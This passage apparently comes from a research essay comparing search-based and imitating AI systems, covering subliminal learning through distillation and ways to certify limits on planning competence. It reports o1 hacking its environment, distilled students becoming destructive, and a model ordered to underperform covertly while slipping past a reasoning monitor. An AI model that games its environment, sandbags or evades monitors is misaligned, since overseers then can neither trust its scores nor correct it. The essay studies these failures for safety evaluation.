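A searcher and its imitator differ most when they have more computing time. Millidge argued that a direct optimizer with more time may find a plan unlike any it has produced before. Leela's rating rose by more than 500 points when its policy network guided a tree search instead of playing alone. Testing a search engine with 400 simulations doesn't show what it would do with 40,000. The policy network can't use extra time, so testing it on a set of positions shows everything it can do in them.

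Thorstad quotes an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell in which a superintelligent system must cure cancer as quickly as possible, so it gives every living human tumours to speed up medical trials. A search might find this plan because nothing in the objective rules it out, but a policy trained to imitate medical researchers would have no examples of it. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would consider infecting everyone, and it refused on moral grounds. We would expect this answer from a system that learned from people, though one answer in a conversation is weak evidence of what a model would do as an agent.

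An imitator can still repeat an unforeseen strategy its teacher found. Ngo and colleagues report that OpenAI's o1 model hacked its own virtual environment to get hidden information it needed for a task. A student trained on records of such runs might copy the hack as a routine. If developers closed the loophole, a searcher could look for another, but the student would probably repeat the old method unless it had learned something more general. Developers could also look for the hack in the records before training the student.

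### What distillation passes on

Checking the records isn't always enough, because a model can pass on traits through data that appear unrelated to them. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. Researchers tell a language model, the teacher, that it loves cats and then have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard answers that contain anything besides numbers and separators. They then train a copy of the original model, the student, on the remaining answers without telling it that it loves cats. When asked for its favourite animal, the student tends to name cats more often than before.

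The original explanation assumes that the teacher and the student start with the same parameters. In a simplified version, let Δ be the small change in parameters that gave the teacher its trait, and let J describe how the outputs on the training inputs respond to small changes in the parameters. Suppose training reduces the squared difference between the two models' outputs. One small step then changes the student's parameters by ηJᵀJΔ, where η is the step size. The overlap between this change and the teacher's is

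Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η |JΔ|²,

which can't be negative. The student therefore moves in the teacher's direction or, at worst, at right angles to it, even if the training inputs are unrelated to cats. As *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) notes, the original argument covers only a single training step.

Dang and colleagues tested whether a dangerous habit could also pass from teacher to student. Their teacher tended to delete files and accounts when it could have archived or suspended them. The researchers recorded it doing safe tasks, such as listing directories, discarded every record that mentioned anything like deletion, and trained students on the rest. When given ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file, the students chose a destructive action first in 35.5% of trials, compared with 1.2% for the original model. In an environment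 where the actions took effect, 33.9% of the students' runs ended with something irreversibly destroyed, compared with 6.4% of the original model's.

The first result ranged from 8.8% to 59.8% across three training runs. Distillation also made students somewhat more destructive even when the teacher had no deletion habit. This increase disappeared once the students could investigate before acting, but the effect of the teacher's habit remained.

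Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, found that subliminal learning mostly depends on a single steering vector, a fixed list of numbers added to the model's activations. The student learns a vector similar to the one that the instruction creates in the teacher. They tested preferences for 16 animals in Qwen2.5-7B, and the four that they couldn't produce with such a vector didn't pass to the student either. If this is the main mechanism, a complicated strategy is less likely than a simple preference to pass through unrelated data.

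The effect can also be fragile. Nief and colleagues used LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights whose size depends on a setting called the rank. In one experiment, a student named wolves in 50.4% of its answers at the best rank, but only 12.9% when the researchers removed the system prompt it had seen in training, compared with 8.9% for the original model. The effect disappeared when they trained all the model's weights, although *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) found it in a small model trained that way.

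Tang and colleagues also showed that the teacher and student don't need to share their starting parameters, training data or even design. But the effect was much weaker between different models. They counted how often a student named the target animal with a higher probability than any control student did:

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
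| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting parameters, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting parameters and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different designs (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

A network trained from scratch on a chess engine's evaluations is therefore unlikely to pick up much this way. A company that trains one version of a language model on the outputs of another version has more reason to worry. Avoiding direct imitation may not prevent the problem, because *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that traits can also pass through the scores a model gives to a student's answers.

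### What imitation may leave behind

A student can copy its teacher's choices without acquiring what produced them. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that the teachers in earlier studies of preferences always liked the animal being tested, so those experiments can't show whether the student acquires the teacher's preference or only the concept. If owls, for example, became more prominent in the student's activations, it might name them for that reason alone.

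A planner's objective may also not carry over to a policy that imitates it. Suppose we record the breadth-first walker's moves to d2 on the four-by-four board and train a policy on them. We can send the walker to a4 by changing its goal, but the policy has no goal we could change, so we would need to train it on new recordings. A policy that receives the goal as an input and has learned from all 240 pairs of start and goal squares could go to a4, because its training included that goal.

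The CoinRun agent, a trained network, provides some evidence that a critic can shape an actor's behaviour without giving it the same objective. The agent's actor chooses the moves, and its critic estimates future reward and guides the actor's training. Langosco and colleagues changed the wall at the end of the level so that the agent could walk through it. The critic gave the highest value to positions just in front of the wall, so an actor with the same objective would have stopped there. Instead, the actor went through the wall and kept moving right in all 114 cases.

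An imitator without an editable objective is harder to misuse, because nobody can give it a new target by changing one component. For the same reason, developers can't correct it that way if it has learned the wrong behaviour. A network trained by imitation may still have an internal goal. Ngo and colleagues count a policy as having one if it consistently selects behaviour by predicting whether that behaviour will lead to certain outcomes, even if the goal is only implicit in the network's activations.

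### The dangers compared

| Danger | Does it need search at run time? | Evidence | Strongest reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent pursuit of the wrong goal | No | Agents ran past coins and hoarded keys (Langosco and colleagues) | The agents were small, and more varied training greatly reduced the failure |
| Power-seeking | No, if training can produce competent policies for many goals | The theorem on retargetable systems (Turner and Tadepalli) | Counting shuffled goals doesn't tell us which goals training will produce (Thorstad) |
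| Deception | Not as a habit, but perhaps to adapt to unfamiliar tests | Digital organisms behaved well only during evaluation (Ngo and colleagues) | A habit may fail on tests unlike those in training |
| Gains from extra computing time | Yes | Leela gained over 500 rating points with tree search | Anyone can add a search program around an imitator |
| Unforeseen strategies | Often to find them, but not to repeat them | o1 hacked its environment during a task (Ngo and colleagues) | Developers can look for such strategies in the training records |
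| Hidden traits from a teacher | No | Students became destructive after training on safe tasks (Dang and colleagues) | The effect is much weaker between different models (Tang and colleagues) |

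## Certifying a limit on planning competence

A system with the wrong goal can do more harm if it plans well, whether or not it searches. Developers could therefore certify a limit on what the system can achieve, without certifying how it plans. This limit wouldn't prevent simple harms such as deleting the wrong file, which takes no planning, but it could help prevent disasters that require a long chain of actions.

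### The claim in full

A competence certificate is a claim of this form:

on tasks from class C, with at most B written tokens and the tools A, the system succeeds with probability at most p whenever a task requires planning deeper than d, with confidence 1 − α.

With α at 0.05, the confidence is 95%. This means that if the true success rate were above p, the system would do this badly in the test at most 5% of the time.

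The depth d must be a property of the task, because the certificate is meant to cover every mechanism. In a star graph, d is the number of links between the start and the target. In chess, a player may recognize a sacrifice without calculating what follows. Defining d as the length of the shortest forced mate is therefore safer, because it leaves open how the system finds the mate. B and A determine which unit the certificate covers, from a single forward pass to an agent with a search program.

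No test can cover every depth beyond d, so developers have to assume that a system which fails at one depth also fails at greater ones. This is usually reasonable, but a larger problem isn't always harder. Qwen 3-32B, for example, failed on star graphs with two branches but solved graphs of the same depth with four.

### What failed tests establish

Suppose a developer draws 300 tasks at random from the class, all deeper than d, and the system fails every one. If its true success rate were p, the probability of 300 failures would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This equals 0.05 when

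p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099,

so the test supports an upper bound of about 1% with 95% confidence. A single success would raise the bound to about 1.6%. Lowering it to 0.1% would take about 3,000 failures without a success.

The bound applies to one attempt. A system with a true success rate of 1% has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts. The certificate therefore has to limit the number of attempts as well as the tokens.

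The 300 tasks also have to be different from one another. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by the AI evaluation organization METR, reports that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent running GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Repeating one task therefore reveals little about the others. If a developer ran 30 tasks ten times each and saw only failures, the system might still be able to solve up to 9.5% of the tasks in the class every time.

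Multiple-choice tasks need a correction for guessing. Suppose a model answers 500 questions on star graphs with five branches and gets 112 right, or 22.4%. Chance is 20%, so its measured skill is (0.224 − 0.2) / 0.8 = 0.03. The 95% upper bound on its accuracy is about 25.5%, which gives a skill of about 0.07, the same as a model that solves 7% of the graphs and guesses on the rest.

A competence certificate should report an upper bound on skill, because failing to detect a skill is weaker evidence of a limit. Xu and colleagues credited a model with planning at a given depth only if guessing would score that high less than once in 100,000 tests. That strict threshold makes sense for showing that a model can plan. But a model that answered 135 of 500 five-branch questions correctly would miss the threshold, even though its skill could be as high as 0.13.

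### Limits from the architecture

Tests measure a network's planning only on the tasks they include, so it would be useful to derive a limit from the network's design. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) proposes using opaque serial depth, the length of the longest chain of computation a model can run without an interpretable step such as a written token.

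To calculate it, they treat the network as a circuit of simple operations, each with one or two inputs. Operations that can happen at the same time count as one step. Adding four numbers takes two steps, because the circuit can add two pairs at once and then add the results. Adding n numbers takes log₂ n steps, rounded up.

Their example is a network with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons and one output. Each neuron in the first hidden layer takes two steps, one to multiply the input by a weight and one to apply its activation function. Each neuron in the second takes four steps, one to multiply its four inputs by weights in parallel, two to add the products and one to apply its activation function. The output takes three steps, one to multiply and two to add. The depth is therefore at most 2 + 4 + 3 = 9.

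It is only an upper bound because a shallower circuit might compute the same function, and finding the shallowest one is usually intractable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated these bounds for Google's Gemma 3 models, where T is the number of tokens:

| Model | Bound | At the maximum length |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 4,370 + 8 log₂ T | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6,036 + 10 log₂ T | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8,482 + 16 log₂ T | 8,754 |
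| Gemma 3 27B | 11,322 + 20 log₂ T | 11,662 |

Doubling the length of the text adds only 20 steps to the largest model's bound. The researchers also released a program that calculates a bound in seconds, though its bounds for these models were about 28% higher than the ones they worked out by hand.

The bound on depth depends heavily on whether a model's intermediate states count as interpretable. In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) examined a model that starts with a block of random tokens and revises the whole block up to 48 times, passing its current tokens and a vector for each position from one revision to the next. Its depth is at most 608,016 if those intermediate states count as opaque, and at most 23,571 if they count as interpretable. These bounds are 28.6 and 1.1 times the figure of 21,235 for the corresponding Gemma 4 model.

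Some evidence supports the lower figure. Engels and colleagues limited the information in each vector to the eight most probable tokens, and the model did as well as before on tests of mathematics, science and programming. But many of those eight tokens were hard to interpret, especially in late revisions, when the model already assigned a high probability to its first choice. The model also did as well under a stricter limit that kept only tokens with a probability above 3%.

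Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, try to settle what counts before training begins. Their version, called NLS depth, treats a model's written tokens as interpretable under three conditions. The model must have learned to produce human-understandable output at that point during its initial training. Developers must not have added new kinds of output, such as hidden vectors or invented tokens. They must also not have changed the model so that it treats its text as another kind of data. Ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't affect the result, even if the model's reasoning becomes hard to read. For a standard transformer,

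NLS depth ≈ L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17),

where L is the number of layers, d is how many numbers the model holds for each token, S is the length of the text, and the brackets mean rounding up. With 60 layers, 8,192 numbers per token and 131,072 tokens, the depth is about 60 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 5,160. No open-weight model that reasons in text exceeds 17,000. A model that feeds hidden vectors back into itself for 1,000 steps would have 1,000 times the depth of a single pass, so the measure clearly separates such designs from current ones.

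The bound is much less useful for comparing similar models. Engels and colleagues' bound is 21,235 for the 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model but only 13,750 for the 31-billion-parameter one. Sheffield and colleagues attribute the high figure for DeepSeek-V4-Pro to a flaw in their own definition, because the figure comes from long chains of very small computations.

### When stored knowledge replaces steps

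A depth limit does rule out some tasks. In the earlier game, SHA-256 scrambles the string after every choice, and each hash of so short a string takes 64 sequential rounds. Following even one 1,000-turn game to its end would take 64,000 rounds, far more than the 11,662 steps available to Gemma 3 27B in one pass. Unless somebody finds a shortcut through SHA-256, the model can't compute the result of its choices in a single pass.

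Most planning problems have more exploitable structure. For example, a fixed maze of 32 × 32 cells can have routes hundreds of moves long. Before the circuit is built, a planner can do the sequential work of finding the best first move for every start and goal, and store the results in a table of about a million entries. The start and goal together take 20 bits, so the circuit can find the right entry by halving the table 20 times. Each halving takes only a few steps, however long the route is.

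Any function has a shallow circuit if the circuit can be an enormous table of answers, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues allow only circuits whose size is at most polynomial in the number of parameters. Sheffield and colleagues set the limit at 10²⁶ operations. These limits stop a table of all possible inputs from making a deep network look shallow, but they don't stop a network from storing a million useful answers, or rules that generalize to new mazes.

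Training can also teach a model to do several steps of written reasoning in one forward pass. Sheffield and colleagues state that this leaves NLS depth unchanged. The architecture stays the same, although the model can now do more without writing anything.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra suggests how large the difference can be. According to OpenAI's chief scientist, its computation is less than twice as deep as GPT-4's. Sheffield and colleagues estimate that it could still be two or three times as deep as that of OpenAI's models just before it. But Astra's time horizon for mathematics without written reasoning was more than eight times that of GPT-5.6 Sol, the model before it. Time horizons are measured in human working time, so we shouldn't expect them to rise in exact proportion to depth. Still, a developer who certified only the depth would have had little warning of the improvement.

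### Proofs about a particular network

A proof based on the trained weights can take stored knowledge into account. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proved guarantees for 151 small transformers trained to pick the largest number from a short list. The simplest proof runs the network on every possible list. A computer can check all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) lists of four numbers from 0 to 63, but there are more than 10¹⁸⁰ lists of 100 such numbers, which is too many to check.

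A compact proof uses an explanation of the network to cover many inputs at once. For example, suppose that attention always favours the larger of two numbers by some margin, and that the rest of the network can never disturb the result by more than that margin. Then the network must be right on every list where both facts hold, and there is no need to run it on each one.

Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies. Shorter proofs required more understanding of the mechanism, and more accurate explanations gave tighter bounds. The main obstacle was the part of the network that looked like noise. A proof has to allow for the possibility that small unexplained errors all add up instead of canceling out, and these allowances accumulate from one component to the next. This was already an obstacle in networks with a single attention layer, so it is a serious problem for models with dozens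 of layers.

The proofs also give a lower bound on accuracy, whereas certifying a limit on competence requires an upper bound. In principle, the method could provide one by proving that a network fails on a large share of tasks. That may be harder for planning, because the proof would have to rule out every combination of heuristics that might produce a good move, not just describe one mechanism that works.

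### Inability arguments

Developers already use less formal versions of this idea. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) describe one type, based on inability, in which developers argue that the system could not cause a catastrophe even if nothing restrained it. The developers have to identify an ability that the catastrophe requires, choose tasks that test it, and show that the system fails them despite serious attempts to make it succeed.

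OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) contains an argument of this kind about biology. Astra stayed below OpenAI's highest danger threshold in all four current tests for that threshold, so OpenAI concluded that the model didn't need the corresponding classification. To avoid mistaking unwillingness for inability, OpenAI also counts refusals as successes. This can change the conclusion. On questions about practical laboratory knowledge, Astra scored 63%, below the expert baseline of 80%, but 90% when refusals counted as correct answers.

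OpenAI tested whether Astra could hide its reasoning by giving it mathematics problems that it needed between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens to solve. Astra had to solve them while doing an unrelated programming task and hide the answers in its code. It solved some of them, but a monitor that could see both its reasoning and its actions always noticed. OpenAI concluded that Astra probably can't hide the kind of complex reasoning that it has to write out. This resembles a competence certificate, with d set at the point where the model needs written reasoning, though that point moves as models improve.

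### Time horizons

The time horizon is the most widely used measure of how long a task an AI system can complete. METR records how long skilled people take to do each task and fits a curve to an agent's success rate against that time. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. The long tasks are ones that people can't easily divide up, such as debugging a system in which each repair reveals a new fault, so a thousand separate one-hour problems don't count as a thousand-hour task.

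The available tasks are becoming too easy to measure the limits of the best models when they can write out their reasoning and use tools. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes even an expanded set of tasks as nearly saturated. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that time-horizon measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. The results have also become more sensitive to how they are analyzed. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that horizons have doubled about every 196 days since 2019, so a limit measured on one generation of models may not hold for the next.

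Without written reasoning, horizons are far shorter, but they have also risen quickly. The UK's AI Security Institute measured 30.9 minutes for Astra on competition mathematics and 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. It warned that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* used a broader set of tasks and gave a range of eight minutes to one hour.

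None of these figures is an upper limit on what a model can do, because a model succeeds on many tasks longer than its 50% horizon. The curve fitted to Astra has approximately the form

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t / 18.7)^0.554),

where t is the time in minutes that people need. It gives the following results:

| Predicted success | Length of task |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1.5 minutes |
| 50% | 18.7 minutes |
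| 10% | about 16 hours |
| 1% | about 1,250 hours |

The last two rows are unreliable. The fit counts the testers' hypothetical tasks of 2 to 96 hours as failures, yet the curve still predicts a 10% success rate at 16 hours. A 50% horizon therefore contributes little to a certificate with p at 1%. For that, a developer would need to run many tasks at the chosen length and count the failures.

When the success rate being measured is near zero, a few faulty tasks can determine the result. If 2% of the tasks have a loophole that lets an agent pass without doing the work, even a system with no relevant ability may appear to exceed a limit of 1%. METR gives a similar reason for not reporting a 99% horizon.

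### How a competence certificate can fail

A system may fail a test because nobody has found the right way to use it. OpenAI therefore describes its capability results as a lower bound, and notes that other prompts, longer runs, more training or different software could reveal more. Even a harmless change can improve results on one task and worsen them on another. Adding a list of numbers to the prompt raised Astra's score in competition mathematics, but a list of ten numbers lowered its score on a numerical test of strategic scheming by 14 points. Testers should therefore try several methods and certify the best result. METR chooses its agent software on one set of tasks and measures performance on another, to avoid selecting a method that happened to do well on the final test.

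The surrounding software can matter as much as the model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results on a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive environments. Astra scored 62.7% when the software let it carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, and 99.9% when the software preserved its reasoning between requests and compressed long conversations. The better result also cost less, $19,000 instead of $26,000. A limit certified with the first setup would have been far too low for the second.

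More training can have a similar effect. In every language model that Xu and colleagues could both prompt with examples and fine-tune, fine-tuning worked at least as well as prompting. They could only prompt GPT-5.4, which managed seven planning steps, so its limit may be higher. A developer who controls the weights can fine-tune the model before certifying it and repeat the test after each later change. If the weights are public, other people can train the model in ways the developer never tried.

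A model that deliberately does badly poses a harder problem, because the test depends on its cooperation. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform on questions about dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor reading its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the questions on which it had underperformed, compared with nearly 100% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On a programming benchmark, the monitor caught none. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably detect Astra underperforming covertly. Astra was following instructions in these tests, so they aren't evidence that it underperforms by choice, but they show that a low score and innocent-looking reasoning wouldn't rule out deliberate underperformance.

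The test tasks may also misrepresent the competence that matters. Astra's horizons without written reasoning ranged from 15 seconds on KenKen puzzles to 2.6 hours on spotting sabotage from an agent's actions, a factor of more than 600. A certificate based on number puzzles would not have predicted how well it spots sabotage. Testing on tasks that are easier than the dangerous one is safer. METR's tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, and agents do worse on messier work. If a system fails the clean version of a task, it will probably fail the messy version too, unless the real situation offers a shortcut that the test lacks.

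### How the two certificates compare

| | Certificate of no search | Competence certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | How the network chooses | What the system achieves |
| Main evidence | Analysis of activations and weights | Failures in demanding tests |
| What people must agree on first | A definition of search | A class of tasks and a measure of depth |
| A policy that imitates a planner well | Can pass | Fails |
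| A weak planner that searches | Fails | Can pass |
| A rarely triggered ability | Hides in the unexplained part of the network | Random tests are likely to miss it |
| Deliberate underperformance | Doesn't remove the mechanism, but may keep it inactive | Can make the certificate false |
| A new search program around the model | Leaves a single-pass certificate true | Requires new tests |
| Further training | Requires a new inspection | Requires new tests |

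The competence certificate is closer to what developers want to know, because it covers imitators and doesn't require deciding whether a spreading signal is a search. It is also more practical, since a developer can run 300 tests today but can't yet explain a whole language model. Its main weakness is that it infers inability from failure. Evidence about the mechanism could help here. The Leela network failed all of Sandmann and colleagues' forgotten puzzles, but a small change to its activations made it solve most of those on which they tested the change. If inspectors find signs of a correct but unused plan, they should refuse to certify inability, even if the system has failed many tests.

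A certificate of no search could also help developers predict how a system will behave with a larger token budget than they tested. If the system doesn't search, even across its written tokens, then giving it ten times as many tokens is less likely to produce a plan unlike any it produced in testing. Developers would still need to test larger budgets, because written steps help with many computations other than search.

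Tests could also reveal that a certificate of no search is wrong. In the ten-turn hash game, a player that doesn't try out alternatives should win about half the time. If a supposedly search-free network won 600 of 1,000 games, inspectors would have good reason to look again, because the probability of doing that well by luck is less than one in a billion. Winning only 500 would be much weaker evidence that the network doesn't search, since it might search well in chess but be unable to compute a hash.

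Inspectors could use a model's opaque serial depth to limit how long a search they might have missed could be. A hidden search within one pass can't take more steps in sequence than the depth allows, although it could examine many alternatives in parallel. For a model with a depth of 5,160, this rules out a search that needs a million dependent steps. It doesn't rule out one that looks several moves ahead in chess, especially if the network has already learned which moves are worth considering.
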